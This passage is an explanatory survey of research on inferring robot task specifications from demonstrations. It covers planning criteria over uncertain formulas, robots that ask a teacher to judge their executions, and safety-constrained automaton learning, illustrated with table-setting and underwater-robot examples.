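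The assumptions can be fairly mild. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) accepts that some normative standard is necessary but argues that it need not be perfect optimality. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. (This is Rohin Shah, who did not work on the dinner-table studies.) Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, when he actually underestimated how long the work would take.

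One study assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and trains a neural network to imitate that planning. Consistent planning isn't enough to identify the reward, because someone who always does the best thing for one reward behaves just like someone who always does the worst thing for the opposite reward. The study therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the rewards for some tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from replacing an exact planner with a neural one outweighed the benefit. For small worlds, where exact planning is possible, this favours an exact planner with a few known human biases built in.

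### Acting on several formulas at once

If the observer is a robot that has to do the task itself, it can try to satisfy several probable formulas at once. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, define four ways to do this. Each gives a score to an execution, meaning one attempt at the task, and counts a satisfied formula as 1 and a violated one as −1:

- *Most likely* considers only the MAP formula.
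- *Maximum coverage* adds up the scores for all formulas, ignoring their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* weights each formula by its probability.
- *Chance constrained* does the same but keeps only the most probable formulas, stopping when their total probability reaches $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk.

Suppose the robot has two candidate formulas. Both require it to put down the bowl and forbid it to put down the fork, but one also requires it to put down the plate before the bowl. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the formula with this extra requirement and 0.7 to the other.

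| Execution | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bowl only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fork put down | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Under minimum regret, the robot puts down the plate first, even though it estimates that the plate is probably unnecessary, because this satisfies both formulas. The name "minimum regret" is slightly misleading, since the criterion maximises the probability that the execution is acceptable. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 70%.

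The criteria can conflict when no execution satisfies every formula. In one test case, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has a probability of 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, so its execution has only a 20% chance of being acceptable. Minimum regret satisfies the third. Maximum coverage makes sense when each formula comes from a different expert and all the experts should count equally. It is a poor fit for an inferred posterior, particularly one that hasn't pooled equivalent expressions, because a goal is then counted once for each way of writing it.

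None of the criteria accounts for the extra time and effort caution can require. In another case, the robot must visit one of three places but is unsure which, and both maximum coverage and minimum regret make it visit all three. That is fine if the trip is short, but less so if each visit takes a day.

Shah and colleagues plan for several formulas by combining the formulas' automata into a single reward machine that tracks progress on all of them. The machine can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but many combinations of states are impossible. In the example with the plate and the bowl, only 5 of 12 combined states are reachable.

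The method was tested on the dinner-table posterior, which contained 25 formulas inferred from 30 demonstrations. The true formula, which allows the eight pieces to be placed in 6,720 different orders, was only the fourth most probable. A robot arm set the table 20 times under each criterion, and a simulator ran another 20,000 attempts.

| Criterion | States in the machine | Violations by the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
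|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable (MAP) formula lacked one of the required orders. A robot that picks at random among the orders this formula allows would get the missing one wrong about half the time, as the simulation shows. (The 10,215 different orders it produced include invalid ones.) The other criteria rarely made this mistake, because the next most probable formulas included the missing order. This is strong evidence against acting on the MAP formula alone, at least when several formulas are compatible and extra requirements are easy to satisfy. The chance-constrained version with $\delta = 0.3$ needed only three formulas to get nearly all of the benefit.

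The more cautious criteria used fewer of the valid orders. This does no harm on an empty table, but a robot working beside people may need the flexibility. Planning for the whole posterior also can't help if the true goal is outside it. If none of the 25 formulas had included the missing order, a minimum-regret plan could have violated it.

### Letting the robot ask

A robot that can ask questions can be less cautious. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* describes a robot that performs the task in a way it is unsure about and then has the teacher judge whether the result is acceptable. It chooses the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, which is also the one whose minimum-regret score is closest to zero. In the plate-and-bowl example, it would put down only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, the plate is probably unnecessary, and if the teacher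 rejects it, the plate probably has to come first. The robot would learn nothing from putting down the plate and then the bowl, because that satisfies both formulas.

In simulations with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid, the robot started with two demonstrations and then asked one to six questions. The experimenters compared it with a robot that performed random actions as its questions and one that received extra demonstrations instead of answers. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions, each with a new goal. The robot that chose its questions inferred goals closer to the true one than either alternative, and its advantage grew with the number of examples.

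The robot that learned only from demonstrations became about as confident as the one that asked questions, but it was wrong more often. The paper suggests that repeated, nearly identical demonstrations made it believe in requirements that the task didn't have. The doubling rule, which both robots used, would have this effect. A question can correct such a belief because the robot tries something that the demonstrators never did.

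In a user study, 27 people then taught a robot arm to set a table, 15 in person and 12 by video. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's executions. Twenty-one of them taught it to place all five objects, with the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The other six taught a task in which the knife and fork were optional and the small plate was forbidden.

The robot then performed the task three more times for each person and never set the table incorrectly. Yet its most probable formula was exactly right for only 14 of the 21 people with the first task and 2 of the 6 with the second. The robot could still succeed because it used minimum regret to act on its whole posterior. That is enough for setting the table, but anyone who took the most probable formula as the goal would have been wrong in 11 of 27 cases, although six of those formulas differed from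 the true one by a single clause.

The method assumes that teachers never misjudge an execution. The robot also has to perform a behaviour to ask whether it is acceptable. To find out whether the host minds if somebody touches the centrepiece, for example, it has to touch the centrepiece. Testing "never spill the wine" this way would mean spilling wine, so it would be better to ask in words.

### Learned specifications in robot controllers

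Some rules are too important to leave to demonstrations or questions. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) have the user state the safety rules, and their method infers only the rest of the task. In one example, an underwater robot should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and stay away from coral reefs. If the demonstrated routes never went near a reef, no number of demonstrations could establish that the robot must avoid reefs, so the user supplies that rule.

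The method learns a deterministic finite automaton with a probability on each transition. It adapts techniques that start with an automaton reproducing the recorded traces and repeatedly merge states that appear to play the same role. Merging lets the automaton accept traces that nobody demonstrated, and some of these could be unsafe. Watanabe and colleagues therefore enforce the safety rules throughout learning instead of checking them at the end. The user still has to provide the propositions and the labelling function.

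A second algorithm turns the automaton into a controller. It treats the task as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns, and searches for a strategy that completes the task whatever the environment does (for example, wherever the fish swim). Several strategies may achieve this, and some use less fuel while others are closer to what the demonstrators usually did. The algorithm computes all the best trade-offs between the two, so the user can decide how much extra fuel the robot should use to follow a preferred order.

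The transition probabilities measure how often demonstrators made each choice, whereas a Bayesian posterior measures how unsure the observer is about the goal. At the dinners, the fork nearly always came before the spoon. A formula must either require that order or leave it out, but an automaton of this kind can represent it as a strong preference, which the robot follows unless that takes too much effort. If the fork had come first at all 71 dinners, the learned automaton would require that order unless merging happened to allow the other one.
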